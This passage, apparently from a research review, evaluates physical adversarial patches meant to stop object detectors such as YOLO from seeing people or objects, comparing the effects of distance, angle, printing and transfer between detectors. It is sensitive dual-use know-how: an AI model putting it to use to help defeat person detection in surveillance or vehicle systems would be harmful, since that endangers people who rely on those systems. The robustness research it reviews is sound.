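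The reconstructed scenes came much closer overall, at 45.96%, partly because errors in opposite directions canceled out. They clearly overestimated success beyond three meters, so Yuan and Zhang base their later conclusions on shorter distances. The effect of angle is also less simple than the first three rows suggest, since between one and three meters the printed patches worked slightly better beyond 45 degrees than from the front. The seven objects may be unevenly represented in the rows, which would make it hard to separate the effects of distance and angle from differences between the objects.

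Yuan and Zhang then used 59 scenes centered on single objects and 28 driving scenes. Patches that worked from the view used to make them often failed outside a narrow range of other views. Training with realistic geometric changes widened this range, but penalties for roughness and unprintable colors did not widen it much. This is some evidence that smoothness alone does not make a patch robust. The color penalty had little chance to help, however, because the patches were tested in reconstructed scenes and not printed.

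### Many patches in one position

Bagley and colleagues compared several patches while keeping everything else the same. In a laboratory with controlled light, they put a flat screen in front of a life-sized cardboard figure and showed the patches one after another in the same position. They used six figures, distances from two to nine meters, and angles of up to 45 degrees to the side and 20 degrees up or down. They also tested a black screen and a patch of random noise as controls, which matter because the detector became less confident about distant figures even without an adversarial patch.

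The patches made from flat-colored regions usually beat AdvPatch in this test, as they had in digital tests on the same detector. The effect of every patch tended to shrink with distance, but it sometimes jumped from one distance to the next, so a test at a single distance could easily rank two patches in the wrong order. Patches generally worked best when they faced the camera, though some still worked at extreme angles. When real people held the patches and moved around, both kinds failed in most of the shifted and rotated positions.

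The results were worse on detectors that had not been used to make the patches. In digital tests, one of the new patches had lowered AP to 27.47% on one such detector, YOLOv5n. Bagley and colleagues repeated these black-box tests with printed patches but left out the results, which they describe as "not good enough to be reported". If other researchers also leave out failures, published tests of printed patches overstate how well the patches transfer.

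This setup would suit a comparison of diffusion, GAN and noise patches. Researchers would need several patches from each method, all the same size and made with the same surrogate detector, and an ordinary picture as a control. They would also need detectors that weren't used to make the patches, and separate results for each distance and angle. They would have to print at least some of the patches, because a screen can't reproduce a printer's color errors. Folds would require another test, because the screen is flat and Yuan and Zhang exclude surfaces that bend. To test whether a picture of a dog stays more effective than colored static on a moving T-shirt, several people would have to wear both.
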